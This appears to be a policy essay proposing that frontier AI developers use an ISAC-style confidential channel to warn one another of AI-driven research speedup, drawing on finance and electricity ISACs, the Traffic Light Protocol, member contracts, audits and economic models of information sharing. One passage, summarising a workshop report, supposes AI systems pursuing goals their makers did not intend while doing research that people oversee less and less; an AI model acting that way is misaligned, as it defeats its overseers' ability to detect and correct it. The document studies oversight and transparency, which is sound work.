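# Sector information sharing centers as a model for confidential warnings of AI research speedup

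## ISACs and AI research speedup: the background

Competing banks warn one another about cyberattacks in confidence through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a member-run body that firms in one sector use to exchange sensitive threat information. Competing frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, might be able to do the same when AI begins to speed up AI research. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An acceleration warning would be a notice from or about one developer that its AI research speedup has reached, or may soon reach, an agreed level. The other developers, and perhaps governments, would receive the warning, but the evidence behind it would stay private.

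### Where ISACs came from

ISACs originated in the United States in May 1998, when President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), a plan for protecting the systems on which the economy and the government depend against physical and electronic attack. Dacey (2004), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, explained the arrangement to Congress for its auditor, the General Accounting Office. The government encouraged each sector to set up a center voluntarily. The center would gather and analyze reports, remove anything too sensitive to share, and circulate the rest within the sector and to federal agencies. The directive suggested a few tasks, such as keeping statistics and a library of past data, but its drafters left the design to the industries, so the centers differ a good deal.

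Banks set up the first ISAC in October 1999. Dacey listed fifteen centers in April 2004, and the National Council of ISACs, through which they coordinate, now has 28 member organizations. Six entries from the council's *Member ISACs* page show the range. The dates up to 2003 come from Dacey, except the date for the electricity center, which comes from its head, Ball (2025), in *Testimony of Michael Ball*. Dacey dates that center to October 2000.

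| Sector | Center | Start | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC) | 1999 | Banks, insurers, exchanges, payment firms |
| Electricity | Electricity ISAC (E-ISAC) | 1999 | North American utilities of all sizes |
| Information technology | IT-ISAC | 2000 | Technology companies |
| Water | WaterISAC | 2002 | Water utilities |
| State and local government | Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) | 2003 | States, cities, counties, school districts |
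| Space | Space ISAC | 2019 | Public and private space organizations |

Each center sets its own membership rules. At FS-ISAC, the board of directors makes them, and applications are open to regulated financial firms and some others, including trade associations and suppliers of back-office systems. FS-ISAC does not reveal which firms belong, or which firm supplied a piece of data, unless the firm agrees. E-ISAC is broader. Ball put it at more than 1,900 member and partner organizations, and the partners include equipment makers. Member agreements and the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) determine how far a recipient may share a warning. TLP is a set of labels, from RED to CLEAR, that the source uses to limit sharing.

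Members, trade bodies or government fund ISACs, often in combination. According to Dacey, FS-ISAC in 2004 offered five levels of service, from a free basic tier to one costing $50,000 a year, and had also received $2 million from the Treasury. NERC, the electricity industry's reliability body, funded E-ISAC from its own budget. Today a firm's FS-ISAC tier depends on its industry and its assets or revenue, according to FS-ISAC's *Join our Community*.

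For more than twenty years, federal subsidies let states and localities join MS-ISAC for free. The Department of Homeland Security cancelled the funding in 2025, and the center began to charge fees. Membership fell from 18,574 organizations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). A handful of frontier developers could pay for a small center themselves, and MS-ISAC's loss of federal funding is a reason for them to do so.

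AI developers would not have to count as a critical infrastructure sector to form an information sharing group. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) promoted a looser category, the information sharing and analysis organization (ISAO). An ISAO may form around a sector, a region or any other affinity, including a response to one emerging threat. Its members may be public, private or both, and it may operate for profit. A White House fact sheet on the order added that existing ISACs could count as ISAOs, and that a single company could act as one. A group of five AI developers would therefore qualify in form, but the order covers information about cybersecurity risks and incidents, and a faster pace of research is neither.

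The name "AI-ISAC" already refers to a different idea. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a center of that name to share intelligence on AI-driven threats. IT-ISAC, the technology sector's center, objected in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that existing centers already circulate such intelligence and that AI is only one of many tools attackers use. Both the proposal and the objection concern attackers, whereas a center for acceleration warnings would deal with what the developers themselves are doing.

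### What AI research speedup means

AI research speedup is the acceleration of AI progress from using AI to do AI research and development. Developers use the current model to help build the next one, and if the next model is better at that work, the one after it may arrive sooner.

Some of this was under way by mid-2025. That July, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports from the workshop that frontier developers were already using their newest models, often before public release, to build better ones. One company employee described generating about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model trains by trial and error,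 far more than he could have made alone. A machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. These accounts are anecdotes, now several model generations old, and the paper also cites a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down.

They also concern single tasks, and speeding up one task usually speeds up overall progress by less. Suppose a team needs ten working days for each experiment: four to write and debug the code, and six to run it, interpret the result and decide what to try next. An AI assistant cuts the coding from four days to one. Coding is now four times as fast, but the whole experiment still takes seven days, so research is only about 1.4 times as fast. If half of the improvement in the company's models comes from such experiments, and the other half from additional computing power, which keeps growing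 at its old rate, the models' capabilities grow about 1.2 times as fast as before.

So 4, 1.4 and 1.2 are all correct speedup factors for the same assistant. A speedup factor is the current pace of progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period. In the example, the earlier period is the time before the assistant arrived, and the entire gain is due to AI. A real company warning that "research has doubled in speed" would have to state the earlier period, how much of the gain is due to AI, and the measure of progress it used, because the warning is close to useless without them.

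What happens after the first gains is a matter of dispute. In the example, even instant coding would leave six days of other work, so research could never run more than about 1.7 times as fast. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to dominate. Toner and colleagues set it beside three other possibilities:

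- AI takes over the remaining six days as well, the productivity gain climbs from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold and then a hundredfold, and human involvement falls toward zero (the "explosion").
- Automation continues, but the research it produces is not enough to drive further compounding gains, and capabilities level off (the "fizzle").
- Progress keeps demanding new kinds of contribution that only people can make, so researchers stay central even if the pace is very fast (the "expanding pie").

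Workshop participants with strong views fell roughly into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. More data may not bring them together, because they interpret the same evidence differently. The camp expecting a plateau sees bottlenecks where the other sees faults in the software tools that will soon be fixed. It also thinks the easy tasks are being automated first, while the other camp thinks automation is spreading. Two developers could therefore receive the same warning, believe every figure in it, and disagree about whether it was alarming. This is a good reason to agree in advance on what counts as alarming.

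The participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and that it justifies preparation now. Toner and colleagues give two reasons for concern. First, as AI does more of the research, people understand and oversee less of it, which makes it harder to catch a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Second, faster progress leaves less time to notice and respond to new capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. In the scenario most relevant to a warning channel, the acceleration happens secretly inside companies and has few outward effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them.

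### Why the evidence stays inside companies

Outsiders can test a released model but cannot watch a company use an unreleased one. Public benchmarks help a little because they show what a model can do before companies have fully adopted it. But they do not reproduce working conditions, and Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for high-level research work, meaning coming up with ideas and setting direction.

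The better evidence is in companies' records and in what their staff know. A developer can compare its best internal model with its best public one. It knows how it divides its computing power, including the share that goes to experiments designed mainly by AI. It can find out how large a task its staff will give to an AI system, how often a person checks the result, and whether it has stopped hiring junior engineers. Some developers also track how much computation they need to train a model to a fixed level of performance, which directly measures improvements in their methods. Most of these signs lag behind the change they measure, and companies would struggle to collect them consistently, but they reflect actual use.

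Developers have commercial reasons to keep research speedups secret. How a company uses its models in its research may be a large part of its advantage, and if that advantage grows, the company will be more tempted to withhold its best model from release. The comparison with banks is weakest here, because a developer that reports a speedup is disclosing information about itself, while a bank that reports a phishing campaign is describing the attacker.

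There are security reasons too. Several developers' safety frameworks, which commit them to precautions as models improve, already call for stronger safety and security measures once a model can automate AI research. This implies that such a model would be worth stealing. A detailed account of how a company achieved its speedup would help a thief or foreign competitor repeat it, and even an announcement without details would show them where to look.

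Toner and colleagues call the information that does reach the public "patchy". Companies have little incentive to spend money on collecting it, and what they do collect is often sensitive. They may also release it selectively, for instance to support a story that attracts investors. They therefore have reasons both to withhold information and to exaggerate, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the public record overstates or understates the speedup. In July 2025, Anthropic published an account of how its staff used Claude Code, its programming tool. It reported that when security engineers handled incidents, problems that had typically taken 10 to 15 minutes of manual scanning took a third of the time. This figure covers one kind of engineering task, so outsiders could not use it to work out how much faster the company's research was going. Toner and colleagues, whose work CSET published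 in January 2026, judged that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, did little to bring out indicators of research speedup.

### Peers, authorities and the public

"Transparency" about AI research can mean three things, which the designer of a warning system has to distinguish. In peer information sharing, a firm tells other firms that face the same problem and can act on the information, usually voluntarily and under agreed limits. In incident reporting, it tells an authority, often because the law requires it, and the authority may investigate or impose penalties. In public disclosure, it tells everyone, including competitors, investors and foreign governments, and cannot take the information back.

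In the electricity sector, NERC both operates E-ISAC and enforces mandatory security standards. A utility might fear that the enforcers will learn of any weakness it reports to the center. NERC therefore keeps the center organizationally separate from its enforcement program, as Ball testified, and utilities share information voluntarily, either under their own names or anonymously. The separation between information sharing and enforcement was less clear at first, since PDD-63 suggested, among other tasks, that ISACs report companies' incidents to a center within the FBI.

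Most thinking about AI research speedup so far has focused on the second and third channels. Toner and colleagues discuss disclosure to government, disclosure to the public, and protection for whistleblowers. One of their options has two tiers, with detailed and sensitive information going to the government and more general information to the public. American developers already have voluntary technical partnerships with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. Toner and colleagues suggest that the government could use existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, to compel private disclosure if necessary. They do not list an exchange among developers as an option, although leading developers share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

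The channels can also interfere with one another. Some workshop participants with government experience praised developers' willingness to share information informally with agencies. Toner and colleagues caution that a strict legal duty could make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers more say over what they disclose. They also caution that it could write into law a list of indicators that soon becomes outdated. Members of a confidential exchange among developers could become similarly guarded if they came to expect every warning to end up as a regulatory filing.

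## How a warning moves through a finance or electricity ISAC

A warning usually starts with something odd on one member's network. Suppose a bank's security staff discover an intruder who got in through a remote-access product that many other banks also use. Sharing is voluntary under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, so they can keep the discovery to themselves. If they share it, they can post the details in the center's alert application, raise them in a members' chat, write to an email list or contact FS-ISAC's analysts directly. Utilities have similar options. E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) lists an email address, a portal, automated feeds and a telephone line staffed around the clock. E-ISAC asks members to report early, even with few details, and to send updates as they learn more.

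### From one report to a sector-wide alert

FS-ISAC's alerts are anonymous by default, but the bank can choose to attach its name. Software confirms that the report came from a member and extracts the indicators of compromise (technical traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses it came from). FS-ISAC checks these against earlier reports and outside databases, and an analyst assesses the submission before FS-ISAC sends the alert.

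FS-ISAC hides identities more thoroughly in CERES, a separate forum for central banks and financial regulators. Under FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules*, the portal verifies that an anonymous sender is an authorized subscriber, but nobody learns which one. Senders must remove identifying details, and staff check that they have. AI developers would want the same combination of anonymity and verification, because an anonymous warning is of little use if it may be a hoax. Anonymity would be much harder to preserve among them, though. Many banks could have sent any given report about a phishing email, but in a group of five developers, a description of the model or the computing power involved would probably reveal the sender.

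The alert carries a TLP label, and FS-ISAC sends it to preset groups, which it can limit by membership tier, region or shared interest. Firms with an automated feed receive the indicators in a form their security systems can load directly. American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can sign up to receive only critical notices. In a crisis, staff contact members individually and may hold a call.

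Each member then decides how to respond. In the example, other banks would search their own records for the same traces and disconnect or repair the remote-access product. Some would report what they found, and FS-ISAC encourages members to post the lessons of an incident once it is over. CI-ISAC's *Operating Rules v6.0* (2026), which bind the members of an Australian center that spans several sectors, require anyone whose report turns out to be inaccurate to send a correction as soon as practicable. AI developers would need that duty more than banks do, because an estimate of research speedup depends on assumptions that may look wrong a month later.

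Besides individual alerts, FS-ISAC publishes a cyber threat level for the sector. Committees of members set a separate level for each of three regions: the Americas; Europe, the Middle East and Africa; and Asia-Pacific. Members can volunteer for these committees, and FS-ISAC chooses among the volunteers based on their expertise and how much information they have shared.

### The attacks on American banks, 2012–13

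In September 2012, attackers began distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks on American banks' websites, in which thousands of computers send a site so much traffic at once that customers can no longer reach it. The attacks came in three waves and lasted into 2013. Enough of the warnings became public to show roughly who learned what and when.

The first notice was an internet post threatening a series of attacks on American companies, beginning with the New York Stock Exchange and Bank of America (Insurance Journal, 2012). Bank of America's site slowed intermittently on September 18, and Chase's had trouble on September 19. That day, FS-ISAC sent its members an advisory that raised the threat level from "elevated" to "high". The scale then had five levels, the highest of which was "severe", according to Converge Digest.

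FS-ISAC's short advisory cited "recent credible intelligence regarding the potential" for attacks and urged members to "ensure constant diligence in monitoring and quick response" (The Green Sheet, *Fraud alert*, 2012). The passages that reporters quoted do not include the source of that intelligence. The FBI may have supplied some of it, since the advisory came right after an FBI alert about criminals who might be disrupting bank websites (McRee, *Financial sector advisory*, 2012).

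This change of level is the closest thing the banks received to an acceleration warning. Members learned that a danger had grown and, judging by the part that became public, had to take FS-ISAC's word for it. The warning was easier to believe because two of the country's largest banks had visibly had trouble with their websites. When an AI developer's research speeds up, other developers have no such outage to look at. The advisory also reached the press within a day.

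More detail followed over the next seven months. The attackers hit a dozen institutions in about six weeks and announced most of the attacks beforehand, according to *Evolving DDoS Attacks Provide the Driver* (2013), a client briefing by the law firm Alston & Bird. On October 19, the Financial Services Roundtable, a trade group of large financial firms, issued defensive strategies for banks and their customers. Its *Cyber Attacks* (2012) put the number of institutions attacked or threatened at 14, and the group was working with FS-ISAC and its own members on the response. On December 21, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote to their chief executives. OCC's *Alert 2012-16* (2012) added that some attackers were using the floods to distract banks while they attempted fraud or stole proprietary information.

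By April 25, 2013, bankers in Oklahoma could download the attackers' addresses. The Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Info on DDoS attacks* (2013) reproduced an FBI message with a spreadsheet of indicators from 7,761 internet addresses in 111 countries. The FBI had by then counted 50 targeted institutions and more than 200 separate attacks, and it said the attackers had taken over poorly protected web servers. Large banks had probably been exchanging technical details well before this. Alston & Bird called the industry's information sharing during the attacks "extraordinary", but did not say when the individual exchanges took place.

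The government later supplied such data in bulk. In Advisen's *US deepens data sharing with banks to deflect cyber threats* (2014), a Department of Homeland Security official said the department's emergency response team had identified 600,000 addresses linked to DDoS attacks and relayed them to companies and foreign allies. Some companies still got notice by telephone or email.

Inside the banks, the information tended to stop at the security department. SC Media quoted the head of a security company saying that chief executives often "found out about attacks on the news". After the 2012 attacks, the chief executives met regularly with FS-ISAC and the trade associations. A warning about AI research speeding up would need to reach executives from the start, because a security team cannot decide to slow a training run or delay a model.

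Bank customers learned little about the cyber attacks beyond what they could see on their screens. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Attacks On Banks More Serious Than Public Realizes* (May 2013) reported that the banks had said little about their efforts to restore service and that industry groups had generally played down the attacks.

### What the Traffic Light Protocol permits

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of teams that handle computer attacks, maintains the common standard for labels, the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The current version, 2.0, has four labels and a stricter variant of AMBER. The invented messages below continue the example of the bank with an intruder.

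| Label | Whom the recipient may tell | Example message |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Nobody. The message is for the individual recipients only. | "The intruder is still inside our payment system. This is for the six people on this call." |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organization who need to know | "They came in through our remote-access supplier. Check your own systems, but do not contact the supplier yet." |
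| AMBER | People in the recipient's organization, and its clients, who need to know | "Block these 40 addresses, and warn any clients whose networks you protect." |
| GREEN | Others in the recipient's community, but not through public channels | "Criminals are targeting remote-access products at banks. Please tell security staff at other banks." |
| CLEAR | Anyone | "The supplier has released a repair. Install it today." |

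Recipients of a RED warning may not pass it on even inside their own company, so a security chief who receives one cannot repeat it to the chief executive. A developer that marked an acceleration warning RED would have to address it by name to everyone who might need to act on it.

The standard defines a "client" as someone who receives cybersecurity services from the recipient, which excludes most customers of an AI company. It defines a "community" as a group with common goals, practices and informal trust. If the sender does not specify the community, recipients should assume that it means everyone who works in cyber defense. GREEN would therefore be a poor choice for a warning meant for five companies, unless the sender stated the limit.

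According to the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the managers of an ISAC may forward an AMBER message to members if the source sent it to the center, on the assumption that the members have agreed to protect it. They need the source's permission to forward an AMBER+STRICT message, and they may not forward a RED one. A company may show an AMBER message to its parent company only if it provides the parent with security services, and it needs the source's permission to show the parent an AMBER+STRICT message. A frontier developer that belongs to a larger group might therefore be unable to share a warning with the people who control its budget.

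Missing labels can also cause mistakes because organizations treat them differently. CISA says listeners should treat unlabeled information in conversation as CLEAR, which means they may repeat it to anyone. FS-ISAC treats unmarked information as AMBER. Its rules, which took effect in 2022, still use WHITE, the old name for CLEAR, and have no AMBER+STRICT. Its AMBER is also narrower than FIRST's because it allows sharing with contractors bound to confidentiality but not with clients. Health-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the health sector's version, is broader than FIRST's and lets recipients share AMBER information with partners as well as clients. A new center would have to choose one set of definitions and write it into its contract.

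TLP has two larger gaps. The labels are "not legally binding", as CISA puts it, and FIRST did not design them to handle licensing terms or encryption rules. A recipient who ignores a label may lose the sender's trust, but the label alone gives the sender no claim in court.

The labels also restrict who may receive a message, but not what a recipient may do with it. CISA notes that a company may use AMBER+STRICT information to protect its subsidiaries without showing it to them. Among banks, this freedom to act on a warning is harmless and usually the purpose of sharing it, but among AI developers it would be a serious weakness. Suppose one developer received a RED warning that a rival had sped up its research by letting AI design experiments. The developer could move half its own computing power to the same approach without violating the label, as long as it told nobody about the warning.

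### What the membership contracts add

ISACs deal with both gaps by contract. To join FS-ISAC, a firm signs an agreement that incorporates the operating rules, which makes the labels binding. Members must limit confidential information to people who need it, return it on request and report any loss. They may use it only in the course of their duties, as the law requires, or to "mitigate risk in their respective organizations". A firm must still respect AMBER and RED labels after it leaves. If a court orders a member to hand over information, the member must try to notify FS-ISAC in time for the center and the affected firms to object. The agreement does not settle whether a statute would also protect the information.

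FS-ISAC members also accept an *End User License Agreement*, which restricts use of the platform's content to "internal operational purposes". A member who violates it can immediately lose access and the fees already paid.

FS-ISAC's *CERES Forum Agreement*, the contract for CERES subscribers, limits access by job as well as by organization. Only staff who need the information and are responsible for security, fraud or the protection of critical infrastructure may receive it. A similar clause could keep a warning of AI research speedup away from the research staff best placed to copy the sender's methods.

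Health-ISAC's *Code of Conduct* is stricter than FS-ISAC's rules about use, while IT-ISAC's *Membership Agreement* is much looser.

| Term | FS-ISAC | Health-ISAC | IT-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information with no marking | AMBER | AMBER | Not confidential |
| Naming the source in an alert | Only with its explicit approval | Only with its authorization | Only if it marked the information "Attributable" |
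| Permitted use | Internal operations and reducing the member's own risk | The member's own internal security | Any lawful purpose, within the markings |

The third row matters most for AI. IT-ISAC's terms let a member use confidential information for any lawful purpose its markings allow, and explicitly leave anyone free to develop competing products. Under similar terms, an AI developer could redirect its own research in response to a rival's warning without breaching the contract. FS-ISAC's wording might not prevent this either, because research is an internal operation and falling behind a competitor is a risk to the organization. Health-ISAC's phrase, "internal security purposes only", comes closest to what developers would need, but they would have to define which responses to a speedup count as security.

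The health center is also more guarded with outsiders. It keeps its member list confidential and gives no government agency direct access to its information, according to Health-ISAC's *FAQ*. When a threat affects the whole sector, staff may pass information to intelligence agencies after removing anything that would identify the source.

CI-ISAC's rules address competitive harm more directly. Members need not share their most sensitive information. If a member accidentally comes across such information belonging to another member, it must promptly destroy the material and discreetly tell the owner, "without seeking any unfair advantage". That would be a useful starting point for AI developers, but it would be hard to enforce. Quiet use of an idea can be harder to prove than a leak, which may leave a trail of emails, because the company can say it was already working on the idea. Both FS-ISAC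 and IT-ISAC exempt information that a recipient developed independently.

IT-ISAC offers one arrangement that would suit developers well. A member can mark a submission "Trending & Analysis Only", in which case the center's staff may study it but do not distribute the raw information to the membership. Developers could give a center their internal measurements on these terms, and it could tell the others only that research was speeding up somewhere in the group. The center would then be a trusted intermediary, receiving raw information from competitors and passing on only what the rules allow.

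Some of IT-ISAC's other terms would work badly for warnings of AI research speedup. Confidentiality lasts two years from receipt. A member who gives confidential information orally must label it as confidential at the time and follow up in writing within ten business days, or the information loses protection. A member making a hurried phone call about a speedup could easily miss one of these steps.

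Expulsion is the main penalty at most centers. Health-ISAC can suspend or remove a member, report an offender to their managers, or refer the matter to the police. Members of an active center have a good deal to lose, because expulsion would end their alerts. Financial penalties are weak by comparison. IT-ISAC caps liability for a breach of confidentiality at twice the member's annual dues, and Health-ISAC's *Membership Terms & Conditions* cap all claims at one year's fees. Those sums are tiny compared with the value of a frontier developer's training methods. IT-ISAC also has a separate contract with each member that gives no rights to anyone else, so a member harmed by another's leak could not sue the leaker under it.

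To stay within antitrust law, FS-ISAC bars its members from discussing "company-specific, competitively sensitive information", including their plans. Banks can still warn one another about attackers under this rule. An AI center could not copy it unchanged, because a developer that tells its rivals how fast its research is going might well be breaking it.

### The separation between E-ISAC and NERC

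FS-ISAC keeps supervisors out of its members' channels, except for authorized staff with a specific need, such as protecting their agency's own systems. It shares a member's information with government partners only with the member's explicit permission. The electricity sector cannot separate information sharing from enforcement to the same degree, because NERC both operates E-ISAC and enforces the security standards.

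NERC relies on a code of conduct and technical barriers to reassure utilities. In a statement reported by Utility Dive, NERC said E-ISAC staff may not share information about possible violations, and compliance staff may not ask them for it. The two groups work separately, with a firewall between their networks. E-ISAC does no compliance reviews, and it removes identifying details before distributing a report more widely, unless the utility agrees to include them. A utility must still make any reports required by law or NERC's standards, so after a serious incident it may need to tell both E-ISAC and an authority.

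The separation is not complete. Ball told Congress that general trends E-ISAC observes can inform changes to the mandatory standards. A report should not lead to a fine for the utility that sent it, but it may contribute to a new rule for all utilities. NERC has had to assure its own overseer, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, that the center does not breach utilities' confidentiality when it shares information for developing standards, as RTO Insider reported in *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing*. For some alerts, NERC can also require companies to report their progress on the recommended protections, which no committee of banks can require of another bank.

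A commission whose report Utility Dive covered found that housing E-ISAC within NERC may hinder some information sharing. It called this "an obstacle without an obvious solution" because the center would probably lose important funding and relationships if it moved out. A critic quoted in E&E News' *Grid's 'town crier' separates cyber signal from noise* thought that the center does good work but could do much more outside NERC. AI developers have no such arrangement to undo and could avoid the problem by keeping their center out of any agency that may later regulate them. They would then have to find their own money, and would have more difficulty obtaining government intelligence.

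### CRISP and automatic detection

In the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), which E-ISAC manages with the Department of Energy, participating companies pay a fee and install a device at the outer edge of their networks. The device sends encrypted data to the Pacific Northwest and Argonne national laboratories, so the program does not depend on a utility noticing an attack and choosing to report it. According to E&E News' *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*, experts at the laboratories analyze the data and send back alerts and defensive tools without disclosing which utility the data came from. The companies keep ownership of their data.

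Government help is the main reason to join. Ball testified that the program draws on the laboratories' analysis and on both classified and unclassified threat information, and that participating utilities serve more than 90 percent of American customers. In October 2022, CRISP began reporting to the department and participants on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that seeks lasting access to infrastructure. Microsoft and CISA told the public about the group in May 2023, so participants had about seven months' notice.

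Utilities outside CRISP receive some of its findings through the E-ISAC portal. But E&E News reported that smaller ones risk falling behind as more of the exchange becomes automatic. It also reported that some utilities had concerns about CRISP, one of the few government-linked programs that actively scan private American networks.

A version for AI developers would continuously collect measurements such as the share of computing power that goes to experiments designed mainly by AI. The intermediary could then notice a speedup that a developer had missed or preferred not to mention. This system would be harder to build than CRISP because each developer keeps research records differently, while an attacker's internet address means the same thing at every utility.

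## How well ISACs have worked

Most evidence on ISACs covers who takes part, how much information they share and what they think of the arrangement. It seldom shows whether a warning stopped an attack.

### What Congress's auditors found

In 2004, Dacey told Congress that ISACs were still struggling to sign up enough of their sectors, build trust and find money. His agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in 2010 that both government and industry were falling short, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010).

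GAO published the most detailed review in September 2023. Its staff interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies, including E-ISAC and MS-ISAC, asking open-ended questions about what helped or hindered the exchange of threat information between government and infrastructure companies. They sorted the answers into categories and reported every obstacle that at least seven of the 21 had raised.

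| Obstacle | Federal agencies (of 14) | Other bodies (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little money or staff | 8 | 5 |
| Limits on sharing classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Information arrives late | 7 | 3 |
| Companies volunteer too little | 9 | 0 |
| Information is hard to act on | 5 | 4 |
| Weak relationships | 6 | 2 |

The FBI did not send out a notice about the October 2021 attacks on election officials until March 2022. CRISP, the electricity sector's detection program, was open to more than 3,000 energy companies, but only 68 had joined by June 2022. The participating utilities serve most American customers, so the companies that had not joined were probably mostly small. When asked what helped, 20 of the 21 bodies named strong relationships.

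Nine agencies complained that companies volunteer too little information, while none of the seven other bodies did. Companies may be more willing to tell one another about attacks than to tell the government. Federal inspectors general had already found that some firms feared business or regulatory consequences if they cooperated with law enforcement. But seven bodies are a small sample, and GAO asked about information sharing with the government, so its review is only indirect evidence of how well banks or utilities warn each other.

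The counts also record opinions. GAO itself objected that the government's cybersecurity plan had no measures of what sharing achieved, and recommended that the White House's cyber office create some. The office accepted the finding but disagreed with the recommendation. Two years later, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that a 2015 law to encourage sharing had "positively contributed" to it, again a judgment about the amount of sharing rather than its results.

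### Automated Indicator Sharing

The 2015 law also led to a program with better data. In 2016, CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) to pass indicators of compromise between computers in real time. Participation is free and voluntary, and participants include agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has audited AIS repeatedly, and the figures below come from its report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

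| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Two participants account for most of the swings in volume. One federal agency had been supplying about nine million items. The Washington Times (2024) reported that it stopped in 2022 because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. Volume recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity platform joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the federal collection. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million items.

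The auditors blamed the loss of participants on CISA's weak efforts to recruit and keep them. An earlier audit covered 2019 and 2020, when participation was highest, and found that the shared information itself was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. CISA officials told DHS OIG that users could cope with the volume but could not pick out what mattered to their own sector. Some organizations wanted to share only within their sector, and AIS had no channel for that. Commercial security software also handled the data format inconsistently.

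The auditors contacted 135 AIS participants and heard back from 10, all private organizations. The respondents found AIS useful, but satisfied users were probably more likely to reply. The program costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

CISA also stopped sharing classified indicators and defensive measures, which it had provided to a small number of infrastructure operators. It shared 2,315 in 2023 and none in 2024, because it had decided that the service's presumed successes did not justify the cost of its technology and staff.

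AIS therefore shows that free membership and automatic delivery are not enough. It is weaker evidence against ISACs, because their analysts select and explain information for a single sector. An ISAC official interviewed for GAO's 2023 review complained that AIS lacked information tailored to particular sectors.

### The free-rider problem

Economists had predicted some of this trouble. A firm benefits from other firms' reports but bears the burden of sending its own, so it is tempted to use theirs without contributing any.

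Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, worked out the consequences for two firms. Each firm chooses its security spending, x, to minimize its total expected cost:

P(x, y) × L + x

L is the loss from a breach and P is the probability of one. The term y is the part of the other firm's security spending that benefits this firm through sharing. If the other firm spends $8 million and shares half of what it learns, y is $4 million. Increasing either x or y makes a breach less likely.

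In the simplest version of the model, a dollar of y protects a firm exactly as well as a dollar of its own. Suppose that firms A and B would each spend $10 million if they were alone. Each can share half of its security information or none, and each sees the other's choice before setting its budget. Gordon and colleagues' formulas then give these budgets:

| | B shares half | B shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
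| **A shares half** | A spends $6.7m, B spends $6.7m | A spends $10m, B spends $5m |
| **A shares nothing** | A spends $5m, B spends $10m | A spends $10m, B spends $10m |

Both firms are equally secure in all four cases, so only the cost differs. If both share, each saves a third of its budget. But if B is sharing, A can cut its own spending further, from $6.7 million to $5 million, by not sharing. B relies on what A sends, so when A stops, B has to spend more on its own security, and A gets half the benefit of that extra spending. If B shares nothing, A spends $10 million whether or not it shares.

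A therefore never gains by sharing, and neither does B. Gordon and colleagues concluded that firms would share nothing without some further incentive, even though their model leaves out several real costs of sharing, such as staff time and the risk of a leak. The model also assumes that a firm does not profit when its rival suffers a breach, and they noted that such a profit would be another reason not to share.

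Early research on ISACs had little data on how well they worked. In a 2002 survey, about 48 percent of respondents said their company told nobody about security incidents, and fewer than 10 percent said it told an ISAC. The oldest ISAC was then less than three years old.

Gordon and colleagues proposed charging each member for the losses that other members actually suffered, minus a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. A firm that withheld information would then pay more if other members lost more as a result. The center would need to verify every loss and know each member's risk of a breach, which would be difficult for a voluntary group. They also suggested varying the membership fees, subsidizing insurance or regulating.

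### When sharing pays

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two firms with competing products choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. Sharing can hurt a firm because information about its breaches may leak and drive away customers. Sharing also makes customers more confident in the rival that receives the information.

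Helping a rival in this way can be profitable for a firm. A rival with more confident customers can raise its price, which eases the pressure on the sharer to keep its own price low. Each firm therefore shares some information but never all of it, as long as the first disclosures help the firm more through this effect than they hurt it through leaks.

In this model, large firms share more because they earn the benefit on more sales. Firms with similar products also share more, provided that one firm's security spending does not pull too many customers away from the other, because they gain the most from gentler price competition. When one firm shares more or invests more in security, the other responds by doing more of both. In Gordon and colleagues' model, by contrast, firms use the information they receive to cut their own security spending.

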